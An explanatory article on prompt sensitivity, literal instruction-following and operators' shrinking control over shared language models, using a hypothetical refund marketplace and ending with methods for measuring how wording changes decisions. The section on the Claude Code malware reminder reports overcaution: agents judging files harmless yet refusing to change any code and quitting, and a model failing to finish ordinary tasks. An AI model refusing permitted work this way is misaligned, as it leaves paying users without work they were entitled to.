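# Getting a stable answer from an AI model you cannot train: prompt sensitivity, literal reading and the limits of operator control

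## What an operator can and cannot change in a shared model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on the text it has just received and on its weights, the billions of numbers that a company adjusts during training to improve the predictions. Few organisations train such a model themselves, and most pay to use one that a provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains and runs on its own computers. An operator, meaning a business or developer building a product, sends text to the model and gets text back. The operator never holds the weights and usually cannot change them, but the provider can replace the model.

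A shared language model is convenient, but it may answer the same question differently when the question is reworded, which is a problem for an operator who needs a dependable answer. Operators who cannot retrain the model have to deal with this through the text they send and a few settings.

A hypothetical online marketplace receives 10,000 refund disputes a month and uses a shared model to grant or deny each one under a written policy. The policy grants a refund when an item is "significantly not as described" and the buyer complains within 14 days of delivery. One buyer ordered a navy jacket, received a black one and complained on day 13. Reasonable people could decide that case either way, which is more tolerable than having the decision depend on whether the policy uses the word "buyer" or "customer". If the wording has that effect in even 1% of disputes, 100 people a month win or lose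 money for a reason that nobody at the marketplace chose.

### What goes into one answer

The prompt is all the text that the marketplace sends for one dispute. It begins with the system prompt, which gives the operator's standing instructions to decide refund disputes, give one decision and stay off other subjects. Next come the criteria, the written rule for judging a case, which here is the refund policy. The marketplace may add examples, which are past disputes with the decisions its staff reached. The case itself comes last, with the listing, the photographs and the buyer's complaint. The model has no other access to how the marketplace works, so whatever the support team takes for granted about the word "significantly" is missing unless somebody typed it in.

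From this text the model computes a score for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those odds, a step that engineers call sampling. Then the process repeats for the next token. If *z_i* is the score of token *i*, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where *T* is a setting known as temperature. Suppose that, at the point of decision, the jacket case comes out at 70% for "grant" and 30% for "deny" with *T* at 1. Ten identical requests would then bring about seven refunds and three refusals. With *T* at 0.5 the odds sharpen to roughly 84 to 16, and as *T* approaches zero the software always takes the token with the higher score. Two companion settings, top-k and top-p, drop unlikely tokens from the draw altogether.

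Many recent models generate reasoning, which providers call thinking, before they answer. They sample each token of this reasoning too, so two runs on the same jacket case can diverge long before either reaches "grant" or "deny".

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights instead. The operator supplies prompts paired with correct answers, and training, as Google Cloud describes it, adjusts the weights to shrink the gap between the model's predictions and those answers. OpenAI accepts as few as 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. A variant, reinforcement fine-tuning, uses a scoring function instead of correct answers. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes a loop in which the model tries many answers, the operator's function scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Either method would train the marketplace's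 idea of "significantly not as described" into the model, so the marketplace would no longer depend entirely on text that it resends 10,000 times a month.

### Why providers prefer one model for everyone

Answering a request does not change a model's weights, so many operators can share the same model. A provider loads the same weights onto many machines and uses them to answer requests from a marketplace, a law firm and a games studio, each with its own prompt. Only the text at the start of a request makes the model act as a refund clerk.

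A fully tuned copy loses this saving, because it takes up memory even when its one customer is sending no requests. Providers reduce the problem by training only a small part of the model. The best-known technique, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), trains a simpler approximation in place of a large matrix of weights, which Microsoft says is faster and cheaper. Google's tuning service for its Gemini models uses adapters, small additions that let a tuned version run on the existing serving infrastructure. Even so, from Gemini 3 onwards Google Cloud charges 1.5 times the base price for requests to a tuned model. The surcharge may not reflect Google's own costs, but it suggests that serving a tuned model costs more even when the additions are small.

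Safety testing also gives providers a reason to limit tuning. Before release, a provider tests one set of weights. Every tuned version is, strictly speaking, a different model, shaped by data the provider did not pick, so a thousand tuning customers mean at least a thousand versions the original tests did not cover.

A customer also loses a tuned version when its base model is retired and has to repeat the work on a successor, which may not accept tuning at all. In the forum post *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a developer described running a production service on tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had scheduled that model to shut down on 17 June 2026, and no Gemini 3 model yet accepted the same kind of tuning.

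*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI explained to developers why it was closing its tuning service. The company said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting is now "cheaper and faster", and that fewer customers need tuning. The quoted passage does not mention safety, so any role it played in the decision has to be inferred. Sawers writes for Tessl, which sells tools for the work around the model and has an interest in the story, but the consultants quoted in the article broadly agree with OpenAI. One of them, Rinat Abdullin, says that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for both vendors and customers. A participant in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* guessed that OpenAI had no computing power to spare, which is compatible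 with the other explanations.

The loss affects some operators more than others, and one whose task is easy to describe may never notice it. In the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a developer who used a tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters wrote that a prompt and retrieved documents had not been enough for a consistent personality. Another worried about accuracy in a specialised profession. These complaints are anecdotal, but they suggest that the loss matters in work where the operator can recognise the right standard but struggles to write it down. Refund disputes are partly like this. The marketplace may hold years of its own staff's decisions, but with a shared model it can use them only by putting some of them into the prompt, and it pays for that added text on every request.

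### Who can still fine-tune in late 2026

Less than two years separate OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) from the company's decision to wind the service down. By then the choice had already narrowed. In May 2026 a developer in the wind-down thread counted only the GPT-4.1 family for ordinary supervised tuning and o4-mini for the reinforcement kind. OpenAI is closing the service in stages:

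- On 7 May 2026, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost the ability to start one.
- On 2 July 2026, so did organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027, the remaining active customers lose it too.

Customers' tuned models keep working until OpenAI shuts down the base models they were built on. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027, so a customer who tunes GPT-4.1 at the last permitted moment can use it for little more than a week. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but according to Sawers, it has confirmed that it will add no new models to the tuning platform while the platform winds down. Customers who follow the recommendation will therefore move from a tuned model to an untuned one.

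Some operators can still tune OpenAI's models through Microsoft, which sells them through its own cloud on its own timetable. In mid-2026 Microsoft listed GPT-4.1 tuning as available to existing customers until at least 14 April 2027, with tuned versions in service until 14 October 2027. In May 2026 it released reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5, with restricted access.

Google has been widening access to fine-tuning, at least for its smaller models. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November 2026, and reinforcement fine-tuning covers Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The announcements of the four Gemini 4 models that Google released in October and November describe limits, prices and thinking levels in some detail, but none mentions tuning.

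Amazon Bedrock, which rents out models from several companies, shows a similar pattern. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists mostly Amazon's own Nova models and Meta's Llama models. The only Anthropic model listed is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Nova 2 Lite and two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B.

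Open-weight models are the exception, because an operator can download the weights and train them without a provider's tuning service. Cloud companies will also do the training for a fee. In March 2026 AWS extended such a service to 12 more models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). Google Cloud offers both LoRA, which costs less and needs less data, and full tuning, which can produce better results (*Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*).

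So most customers cannot tune the newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models, but they can tune some others on the market. The marketplace could tune a smaller or an open model if it were willing to give up the leading ones and take on the upkeep, though tuning might not fix its problem with wording.

### Settings that newer models refuse

Operators who could not train a model used to have several other ways to influence how it produced its answer. Providers have been removing these as well, and the removals are most clearly documented for Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* covers the end of prefilled answers, its migration guide for Claude Opus 5 covers the end of sampling settings, and its *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* covers the two most recent removals. A request that uses a removed control returns an error.

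| Control | What it allowed | Where it ended | What Anthropic suggests instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answer | Writing the first words of the reply for the model to continue | Claude 4.6 models | Output schemas, direct instructions |
| Temperature, top-p, top-k | Making the draw of tokens more or less random | Claude Opus 4.7 | Prompting |
| Switching thinking off | Getting an answer with no reasoning before it | Claude Opus 5.5, and the Fable 5 models | A lower effort setting |
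| Forced tool use | Compelling the model to call a tool, or one particular tool | Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 | Strict tool definitions, and saying in the prompt when the tool applies |

Prefilling let an operator write the start of the model's reply, and it was effective. The marketplace could have started the reply with "Decision:", leaving the model little to do except supply the next word. Operators also used prefilling to suppress introductory chatter, resume interrupted answers and get around needless refusals. Anthropic justifies removing it by arguing that models now follow instructions well enough that most of these uses don't need it.

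Losing the temperature setting matters less than it seems. Anthropic points out that a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models either, though many operators used it believing it made the model deterministic. A low temperature did make the model more likely to pick its most probable tokens, as the formula above implies, and operators can no longer use it for that on these models.

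Thinking runs by default on Claude Opus 5, but an operator can switch it off at moderate effort settings. On Opus 5.5, it is always on.

Google has made some of the same changes. Since Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on 21 July 2026, Google Cloud has rejected requests to those models that end with a prefilled answer. It accepts requests with custom values for temperature, top-k and top-p but ignores the values. This is arguably more dangerous, because a program that sets temperature to zero keeps running without an error even though the setting has no effect.

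### What remains

An operator still controls mainly the text given to the model. It can word the question and the criteria, explain the reasons behind a rule, choose and order the examples, and clearly separate the policy from the case. Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure, and advises operators to choose examples that resemble their real cases and cover edge cases.

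An output schema formally describes the form an answer must take. For a task like the marketplace's, Anthropic recommends a field that lists the valid labels. If "grant" and "deny" are the only permitted values, the model cannot reply "partial refund" or write a paragraph of sympathy. This is the firmest control the operator has left, but it governs only the form of the answer. The schema guarantees that the jacket gets one of the two labels but doesn't affect which one.

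The effort setting influences how much the model thinks before it answers. On recent Claude Opus models the levels are low, medium, high, xhigh and max, and Gemini 4 models have comparable thinking levels. More effort costs more and takes longer. Anthropic recalibrates the levels between models and advises customers to test them again each time, so a level chosen for one model may not suit the next.

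Tools are functions that the model can call, such as a search of the order database. They let an operator settle questions of fact without relying on the model's judgement. For example, the marketplace can have ordinary software calculate whether the complaint arrived within 14 days and pass the result to the model. On Opus 5.5, the operator can offer or withhold a tool but can no longer force the model to use it. The effect of an instruction to look up the delivery date therefore depends on its wording, as with any other instruction in the prompt.

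### Three ways an answer can change

Imagine that the jacket dispute came out as "grant" last week and comes out as "deny" today. There are three quite different explanations.

Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's answer when the wording or format of a question changes but the meaning stays the same. For example, someone on the support team might tidy the policy by replacing "buyer" with "customer" and moving the criteria below the case. The rule is the same, but the model receives different text and computes different scores, which can change its answer in a close case.

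Run-to-run variation occurs when the operator sends exactly the same prompt again and the model happens to draw a different answer. This would happen often in the 70-to-30 case above and hardly ever in a dispute over an empty box. Since even a temperature of zero did not guarantee the same answer, the marketplace should expect some variation on any of these models.

A version change happens when the provider replaces the model or alters the software around it. Anthropic documents several examples. Claude Opus 4.7 takes prompts more literally than Opus 4.6 did, especially at lower effort, and does not silently extend an instruction from one item to another. If the refund policy counts a wrong colour as significant for clothing but doesn't mention shoes, the older model might well have applied the rule to shoes and the newer one might not. The default effort setting can also change. A request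 that doesn't specify effort ran at high on Opus 5 and runs at medium on Opus 5.5, so the marketplace could lower the effort by switching models, without editing a word of its prompt. Providers usually announce retirements in advance, so the operator at least knows when this kind of change will happen.

In practice the three overlap, because a test of new wording is also a second run. Suppose the marketplace sends 1,000 old disputes through the model twice with an identical prompt, and 10 decisions differ. It then rewords the policy and runs the disputes again, and 40 decisions differ from the first run. Roughly 30 of those changes are due to the wording, but without the repeated run the marketplace would have attributed all 40 to it. A team that rewrites its policy in the same week as it moves to a new model has a harder problem, because it can't tell which of the two changed the decisions.

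## Writing the question and the criteria for a model that reads literally

Most policies leave out cases their authors never thought to mention. The marketplace grants a refund only if "the buyer" complains within 14 days of delivery. Suppose the buyer gave the jacket to his sister as a present, and she sends the complaint. A support clerk would probably accept it, since the deadline exists to bring complaints in early and it hardly matters who sends them. A model may refuse it because the policy mentions only the buyer. That refusal would be an example of literalness, which means following the words of an instruction without supplying what the writer left unsaid.

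Literalness is easy to confuse with accuracy, obedience and prompt sensitivity. A model is accurate if its decisions match the ones the marketplace wants, obedient if it carries out its instructions rather than skipping or refusing some of them, and prompt-sensitive if rewording the prompt changes its decisions. The model that turns the sister away is obedient but inaccurate. It may also be stable, turning away every gift recipient however the policy is phrased. An operator can often fix a stable mistake like this by adding the missing words, which is easier than dealing with a model that accepts gift recipients on some days and not on others.

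The policy's omission of gifts is a separate issue from literal reading. Researchers use the term underspecification when a prompt leaves out something the answer depends on. The omission is there whichever model reads the policy, but how literally a model reads affects how it responds to the omission.

### Which mistakes are literal readings

In the simplest cases, a writer states a rule once and means it to apply throughout. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, that model does not infer unstated requests. An operator who wants the same format throughout a document should therefore write "Apply this formatting to every section, not just the first one".

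Anthropic gives a less obvious example from code review. A team instructs the model to "only report high-severity issues". Opus 4.8 may search the code as thoroughly as an older model, find the same bugs or more, and then leave out those it judges less severe. The share of reported bugs that are real usually goes up, but the share of real bugs that get reported can go down. A team that tracks only the second figure would conclude that the new model is worse at finding bugs, when it is better at finding them and follows the instruction more strictly.

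Requests phrased as questions are harder to classify. In its guide to the Claude 4 models, Anthropic notes that a user who asks "can you suggest some changes" will sometimes get suggestions and no edits, even if the user wanted edits. It recommends "Change this function to improve its performance" instead. In this example, the model treats "can you" as a polite request rather than a yes-or-no question, but it doesn't treat the request for suggestions as a polite request for edits. Literalness is therefore a matter of degree, and it isn't always a fault, since many people who ask for suggestions want only suggestions.

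The car-wash question, which spread on social media in early 2026, is probably not another case of literal reading, although it looks like one. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces it to a Mastodon user named Kevin, who told Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. All four told him to walk, which would have left the car at home.

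One could call that literal, because Kevin never mentioned that the car had to be there and the chatbots failed to supply it. The experiments in *The Model Says Walk* (2026) point to a different cause. The researchers gave seven models versions of the question and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favours walking. Six of the seven models preferred walking under all six phrasings of the question, with average scores from 2.2 (odds of about 9 to 1) to 13.8 (about a million to one). The researchers then altered parts of the question. Hiding, neutralising or contradicting the distance moved every model towards driving, whereas altering the goal of getting the car clean had smaller effects in no consistent direction. If the models had gone wrong only because the question didn't say the car had to be there, hiding the distance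 shouldn't have helped, since that requirement was still unstated. The short distance itself seems to have pulled them towards walking, which *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls salience bias.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favored driving under every phrasing, so it would have received full marks on a single test question. But its score also varied with the distance, which means the length of the walk counted against the need for the car, when only the need for the car should have counted.

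These scores are taken at a fixed point directly after the question, before the model has had a chance to reason. That fits an observation by Chris Hay of IBM, quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, that the failures came mostly from smaller models and models with thinking switched off. Hay's colleague Marina Danilevsky adds that the famous version of the question no longer works as a test because models have since learned it.

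The marketplace needs to know which mistake the model made because each needs a different fix. Adding a sentence about gifts should solve the problem if the model refused the sister because of the word "buyer", but would do little if it refused her because "day 13" in the file made the complaint look late.

### How the reading has changed since 2022

In 2022, Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick found that early models did about as well with misleading instructions as with sensible ones, which suggests that the meaning of the instructions had little influence on them.

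Providers then trained their models to follow instructions precisely. OpenAI did this with GPT-4.1, and Anthropic with the Claude 4 models, which added fewer unrequested extras than their predecessors. Anthropic told customers who missed the old "above and beyond" behaviour to ask for it. For example, someone who wanted a rich analytics dashboard now had to ask for as many relevant features as possible.

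Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, "takes the instructions literally", whereas earlier models had interpreted instructions loosely or skipped parts of them entirely. It presented the change as an improvement, and for careful writers it is one, because they can't plan around a model that skips instructions. But operators had written their existing prompts for the earlier models. A support team that wrote "ALWAYS ask for a photograph" because the old model often failed to ask might find that the new one asks for a photograph even when a customer reports that a parcel never arrived. Anthropic advised users to re-tune their prompts.

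Opus 4.8 still reads prompts literally, which Anthropic considers an advantage for carefully tuned prompts, extracting data into fixed formats and any process that needs predictable behaviour. Refund disputes fit that description fairly well.

The next generation follows this trend only in part. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a brief instruction now steers most of that model's behaviour as well as a list naming each behaviour, and detailed instructions written for older models can make its output worse. The model sometimes does things nobody requested, such as drafting an email. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that Opus 5 might still take "only report high-severity issues" literally and report less, but also that it can add steps to a task or apply its own idea of what the task should be. A model can therefore apply a threshold strictly and still change the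 scope of the same task.

Anthropic also rewrote the long system prompt for Claude Code, its coding agent. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar reports that the company removed over 80% of the prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5 "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations".

The old prompt, for example, told Claude to write no code comments by default and never to write multi-line comment blocks. This protected users from the inaccurate comments that older models wrote, but it was wrong for very complex code and for users who wanted documentation. The new prompt tells Claude to match the commenting, naming and idiom of the surrounding code. Some of the old rules also conflicted with other instructions. Anthropic's staff found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and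 "DO NOT add comments". According to Shihipar, Claude could generally work out what the user wanted but had to think harder to do it.

The marketplace shouldn't conclude that it can cut its refund policy by 80%. Anthropic measured the effect on coding, where the model can learn local standards from the surrounding files, but a model deciding one refund has no such files. Much of what Anthropic deleted also covered matters that a capable programmer could judge sensibly without instructions, whereas a 14-day deadline is a choice the model couldn't work out through good judgement. Shihipar likewise advises leaving out what the model can see for itself and writing down the opinions and practices specific to the team.

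Anthropic's advice on examples is harder to reconcile. Its general guide calls them one of the most reliable ways to steer a model, and its Opus 4.8 guide recommends positive examples of the style an operator wants. But Shihipar argues that examples of tool use confine the newest models to a narrow range of approaches. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Anthropic staff go further and no longer consider adding examples to a system prompt best practice, even for Opus 4.8. They also say that lists of prohibitions can lower the quality of results. The advice on examples may differ because it is meant for different kinds of work. A coding agent needs latitude, but the marketplace wants its model to stay within a narrow range, so its prompt should probably still include past decisions.

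How to write the question and criteria therefore depends on the model. Opus 4.8 needs the scope of a rule spelled out, while Fable 5 may do better with a purpose and a few firm boundaries. The evidence for these differences comes mostly from Anthropic's descriptions of its own products, and its guides include no measurements of literalness, so an operator should treat the guides as suggestions about what to try first.

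### The malware reminder in Claude Code

A loosely worded instruction caused problems in Anthropic's own products. Until spring 2026, Claude Code's file-reading tool added a reminder to every file it opened that the model should assess whether the file was malware. In a forum post titled *Regression*, a developer described the effect on a job running in Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic hosts the agent. The agent read a file, spent time and tokens analysing it and found it harmless. It then interpreted the reminder as a ban on writing or changing any code, and quit. The developer's company paid for each of these sessions.

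This could happen with an instruction such as "Check whether this file is malware. You must refuse to improve the code." Anyone who understands the purpose will add "if it is malware" to the second sentence, but a strictly literal reader will treat the two sentences as separate orders and apply the second to every file.

Anthropic's release notes confirm that there was a problem but don't establish its cause. According to a copy of the notes on the tracking page *Claude Code* (2026), the company fixed a bug on 22 April 2026 that affected subagents, the helpers that a main agent starts for part of a job. Subagents running on a different model from the main agent had been wrongly flagging files with a malware warning. On 1 May Anthropic (2026) removed the reminder from the file-reading tool, saying it could cause "spurious refusals" on "legacy models".

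Some of the evidence points to Opus 4.7. Bolt, a service that builds web applications from written requests, told customers that Opus 4.7 was commenting on whether ordinary code was malicious or benign and sometimes failing to finish its task. It suggested switching to Opus 4.6 or Sonnet until it had a fix. These faults would make sense if closer reading had made a harmless ambiguity harmful. But Bolt described the problem as a formatting issue in the model's output, and Anthropic is unlikely to have called Opus 4.7 a legacy model when it was the current Opus. Literal reading by Opus 4.7 is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

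The wording needs the same fix in any case. The condition should be in the same sentence as the prohibition, and the ordinary case, which covers nearly every file the agent will open, needs its own instruction: "If the file is malware, do not improve it. Otherwise continue with the task."

### How often models fill the gaps themselves

Models often infer requirements that a prompt leaves out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that they did so by default 41.1% of the time. But prompts that left requirements out were twice as likely to get worse when the model or the prompt changed, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%.

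This makes a successful test misleading. The marketplace might try its policy on a few gift disputes, see sensible decisions and assume that the policy covers gifts, when the model is actually supplying a rule that the policy lacks. Its successor might not. The 41.1% figure predates Opus 4.7 and later models, so it is a poor guide to how often current models fill such gaps, but relying on them to do so is still risky.

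Yang and colleagues found that writing every requirement into the prompt did not consistently help, because models can follow only so many instructions and requirements can conflict. Standard tools that optimise prompts automatically brought little benefit. Their own method, which takes the requirements into account, improved performance by 4.8% on average. An operator therefore has to choose which missing requirements to add, and it makes sense to start with those that affect real cases.

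### Rewriting the refund rule

The marketplace begins with a single line of 20 words:

> Grant a refund if the item is significantly not as described and the buyer complains within 14 days of delivery.

The disputes that follow are invented, and another marketplace might reasonably want different outcomes. The aim is for the result to depend on the text rather than on the model's guess about the text.

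**Scope.** The first addition sets out what the rule covers and who can use it:

> This applies to every item on the site and every feature that the listing states or shows. If the item was a gift, the recipient may complain in the buyer's place.

The sister's complaint about the jacket now counts, and so does a complaint that a saucepan ordered in blue arrived in green. A literal model might otherwise have ignored the saucepan's colour, particularly if all the prompt's examples that mentioned colour were about clothes.

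**Purpose.** The next addition explains what the rule is for and replaces a vague threshold with a test:

> The purpose is to make sure people get what they chose. A difference is significant if it might have led a reasonable buyer to choose something else.

This settles the original dispute. The buyer who ordered a navy jacket and received a black one gets a refund, because colour is one of the main reasons for choosing one jacket over another, while a buyer whose charging cable is a centimetre shorter than advertised gets no refund. For code reviews in which Opus 4.8 filters its own findings, Anthropic recommends a concrete threshold rather than a word such as "important", and "significantly" has the same weakness.

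Anthropic has advised giving the reason for a rule through several generations of models. The Claude 4 guide contrasts "NEVER use ellipses" with a version explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. The explanation also covers symbols that the writer forgot to ban. The Fable 5 guide recommends giving the intent behind a request so that the model doesn't have to infer it.

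**Exceptions.** Some differences shouldn't lead to a refund however much they matter:

> Deny the refund if the buyer agreed to the difference before the seller sent the item.

A seller runs out of walnut picture frames and offers oak. The buyer writes back that oak is fine, receives the oak frame and then complains that the listing promised walnut. The buyer would have had a good claim before the rule included this exception, but now the claim fails.

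**Priority.** When two parts of the rule point in opposite directions, the model needs to know which comes first:

> Apply the 14-day limit first. Deny a late complaint however large the difference.

Suppose a camera advertised as working arrives broken, and the buyer complains on day 16. The original line implied a refusal, but the sentence about purpose weakened that implication, because this buyer plainly didn't get what they chose. Additions can create new conflicts, which is a reason to write the priorities last. As before, ordinary software can count the days.

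**Undecidable cases.** Finally, the model needs something to answer when the file doesn't contain the facts:

> If the listing, photographs and messages do not show what the seller promised or what arrived, answer "refer". Do not answer "refer" merely because the decision is close.

A buyer claims that a gold ring is only plated, the seller insists that it is solid, and no photograph could show who is right. If the schema permits only "grant" and "deny", the model has to guess, and the marketplace can't distinguish that guess from a well-founded decision. The schema therefore needs a third value, "refer", which sends the dispute to a member of staff. The last sentence discourages the model from referring every difficult case. Anthropic similarly suggests that Fable 5 should pause during long jobs only if the work requires the user.

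The finished rule has 136 words. It still requires judgement, since two models could disagree about what might sway a "reasonable buyer", but the remaining disagreements should be about the case rather than what the policy covers. Some of the additions may be unnecessary for a particular model. Fable 5 might accept the sister's complaint based on the purpose alone, whereas Opus 4.8 is more likely to need the sentence about gifts.

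### When longer criteria make answers worse

The new rule is nearly seven times as long as the old one, and models miss more instructions as the number grows. The best-known measurement of this is IFScale, a 2025 benchmark by Jaroslawicz and colleagues. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) says they gave 20 models from seven providers between 10 and 500 instructions at once, each to include a particular keyword. The strongest models' accuracy held steady up to a point and then declined more sharply, a pattern known as threshold decay.

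The refund rule has fewer instructions than even the smallest of those loads, which is somewhat reassuring. But including a keyword is much simpler than applying an exception, and weaker models start missing instructions at smaller loads. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) tested open models that are now old. The best one followed 88% of instructions when given two and 66% when given ten, while the worst fell from 56% to 39%. Techniques for checking and revising the answers recovered at most 7 percentage points with two instructions and 4 with ten.

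Small failure rates also compound. If a model follows each instruction with probability *p*, and its failures are independent, it follows all *n* of them with probability *p^n*. At 98% per instruction, it follows all of ten instructions about 82% of the time, and all of thirty about 55% of the time. This overstates the risk for criteria like the marketplace's, where most clauses are conditional. The exception for agreed differences doesn't apply to a dispute in which nobody agreed to anything, so a typical decision depends on two or three clauses. The risk is greater for a style guide, because every rule applies to every sentence.

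Models follow longer instructions even less reliably. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested models on instructions for agents that averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, and found that models rarely followed overly long ones perfectly. The paper suggests dividing such a task into smaller ones with shorter instructions. The marketplace could send one request to establish what the listing promised, what arrived and whether the buyer had agreed to a change, and a second to apply the rule to those facts. Anthropic's remedy for the code-review problem is similar. The model first reports every bug it finds, and a separate step filters them. Dividing the task requires an extra request, and a mistake in the first step carries over into the second.

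The rest of the prompt can also interfere with a well-written rule. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested the car-wash question again on Claude Sonnet 4.6, using a short set of instructions for reasoning through a problem. With those instructions alone, the model recommended driving in all 100 trials. When the researchers placed the same instructions inside a longer prompt from a working product, the model recommended driving in none of 20 trials with one version of the prompt and 6 of 20 with another. Only two of those six answers also recognised that the car had to be there. The test covered one question and one model, and it didn't separate the effect of the longer prompt's length from that of its content. Still, the marketplace should test its refund rule inside the full prompt it will use.

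It should also remove whatever the rule doesn't need. If none of last year's disputes depended on a clause, that clause can probably be cut, unless the case it guards against would be very damaging. Conflicts with older text matter more than length. A system prompt first written for a chat assistant may still open with "Always put the customer first", which the model then has to reconcile with a deadline meant to turn some customers away.

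## Measuring how far the answer depends on the wording

The marketplace's new refund rule is 136 words long, and another member of staff would have worded it differently. To find out how many buyers the choice of wording affects, the marketplace can write several versions of the rule, run the same disputes through the model under each one and count the decisions that change. This test doesn't require access to the model's weights, but it needs careful design, because a bad test can miss most of the changes or show changes that aren't real.

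### Setting up the test

The test starts with a random sample of last year's real disputes, which shows how often the wording changes the decision in ordinary traffic. Choosing only hard cases produces more changes, which helps find weak spots but exaggerates the rate. If staff agree on the right decision for each dispute, the marketplace can use the sample as a reference set to measure accuracy as well as stability.

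The different wordings must mean the same thing to people who know the job. Replacing "buyer" with "customer" is harmless, but replacing "within 14 days of delivery" with "within 14 days of receiving the item" can change the deadline, because a neighbour may have held the parcel for a week. In such a dispute, a model's decisions can differ between the two versions and both be correct.

A language model can draft rewordings quickly, but two or three people from the support team should read them and discard any they would apply differently. For the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (University of Potsdam, 2026), Sadrieh screened a large set of question templates by hand in this way. One rejected template asked what the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" was asking for, and accepted only the answer "other location". Nobody could guess that label without seeing the list it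 came from, so keeping the template would have made every model look more sensitive to wording than it was.

The marketplace then sends every dispute under every wording several times. With 200 disputes, 5 wordings and 5 repeats, that makes 5,000 calls. Each call should use the full production prompt and the usual effort setting. Sending the calls in random order also helps, because a change on the provider's side would then affect all five wordings instead of just one.

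Scoring is simple when the answer is a label, but harder when the model is an agent that acts on a system, because the agent can describe its work differently in two runs and still do the same thing. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a test for agents, therefore defines a correct result by the state the agent leaves the system in. For a refund agent, that would mean checking whether the buyer got the money.

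### Spread, flips, sensitivity and consistency

Let ŷ_ia be the model's majority decision on dispute *i* over the five repeats of wording *a*, and let y_i be the decision that staff agreed on. With *N* disputes, the accuracy of each wording and the best-to-worst spread are

Acc_a = (1/N) Σ_i 1[ŷ_ia = y_i]

Spread = max_a Acc_a − min_a Acc_a

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The spread can only grow as the marketplace adds wordings, so a figure from 5 wordings isn't comparable with one from 50.

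The flip rate between wordings *a* and *b* is the share of disputes they decide differently:

F_ab = (1/N) Σ_i 1[ŷ_ia ≠ ŷ_ib]

Two of the five wordings could each lead the model to grant refunds in 80 of the 200 disputes, but not the same 80. Suppose the model never answers "refer" and grants only 68 of those refunds under both wordings. Each wording then produces 12 refunds that the other doesn't, so 24 disputes, or 12%, get opposite rulings. A manager who looked only at the totals would miss this. At 10,000 disputes a month, the choice between two equally good drafts would decide the outcome for about 1,200 buyers.

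Two wordings can also be equally accurate while giving different decisions. If each is right in 12 of the 24 disputes, the gap in accuracy is zero, even if they are right in different disputes. When there are only two possible decisions, the gap can't exceed the flip rate, but it can be far smaller.

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, propose two further measures for tasks in which a model sorts cases into labels. They were responding to a problem that programmers know well. In one of their examples, adding an article to the definition of a category changed how GPT-3.5 classified a question. Their measures begin by averaging the model's answers to a case *x* over *Q* wordings:

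p(y|x) = (1/Q) Σ_q p(y | x, wording q)

Sensitivity is the entropy of that average, a standard measure of how evenly the answers are divided, scaled by the number of possible labels *L*:

S(x) = − Σ_y p(y|x) ln p(y|x) / ln L

This measure is 0 if every wording produces the same label and 1 if the answers are split evenly among all the labels. Like the flip rate, it can be calculated without a set of agreed correct answers.

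Consistency compares two cases, *x* and *x′*, that ought to get the same label:

Con(x, x′) = 1 − ½ Σ_y |p(y|x) − p(y|x′)|

If sensitivity and consistency are both high, the same rewordings cause the same mistakes in many cases, and editing the prompt will probably help. If consistency is low, the mistakes are scattered, and the model itself may be the problem.

Errica and colleagues also used sensitivity to repair a prompt. They had Llama 3 sort questions by the kind of answer required, using 30 wordings of the task, and then looked at the ten most sensitive questions. All ten asked for a date, such as when the Hindenburg crashed, and the prompt didn't say which category dates belonged to. They added a sentence saying that dates count as numbers, and correct answers to the ten questions rose from 152 to 259 out of 300. The improvement might be smaller on date questions they hadn't picked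 for being unstable, but the method takes little work. The marketplace's staff could read the ten disputes with the least stable answers and look for something the rule leaves out.

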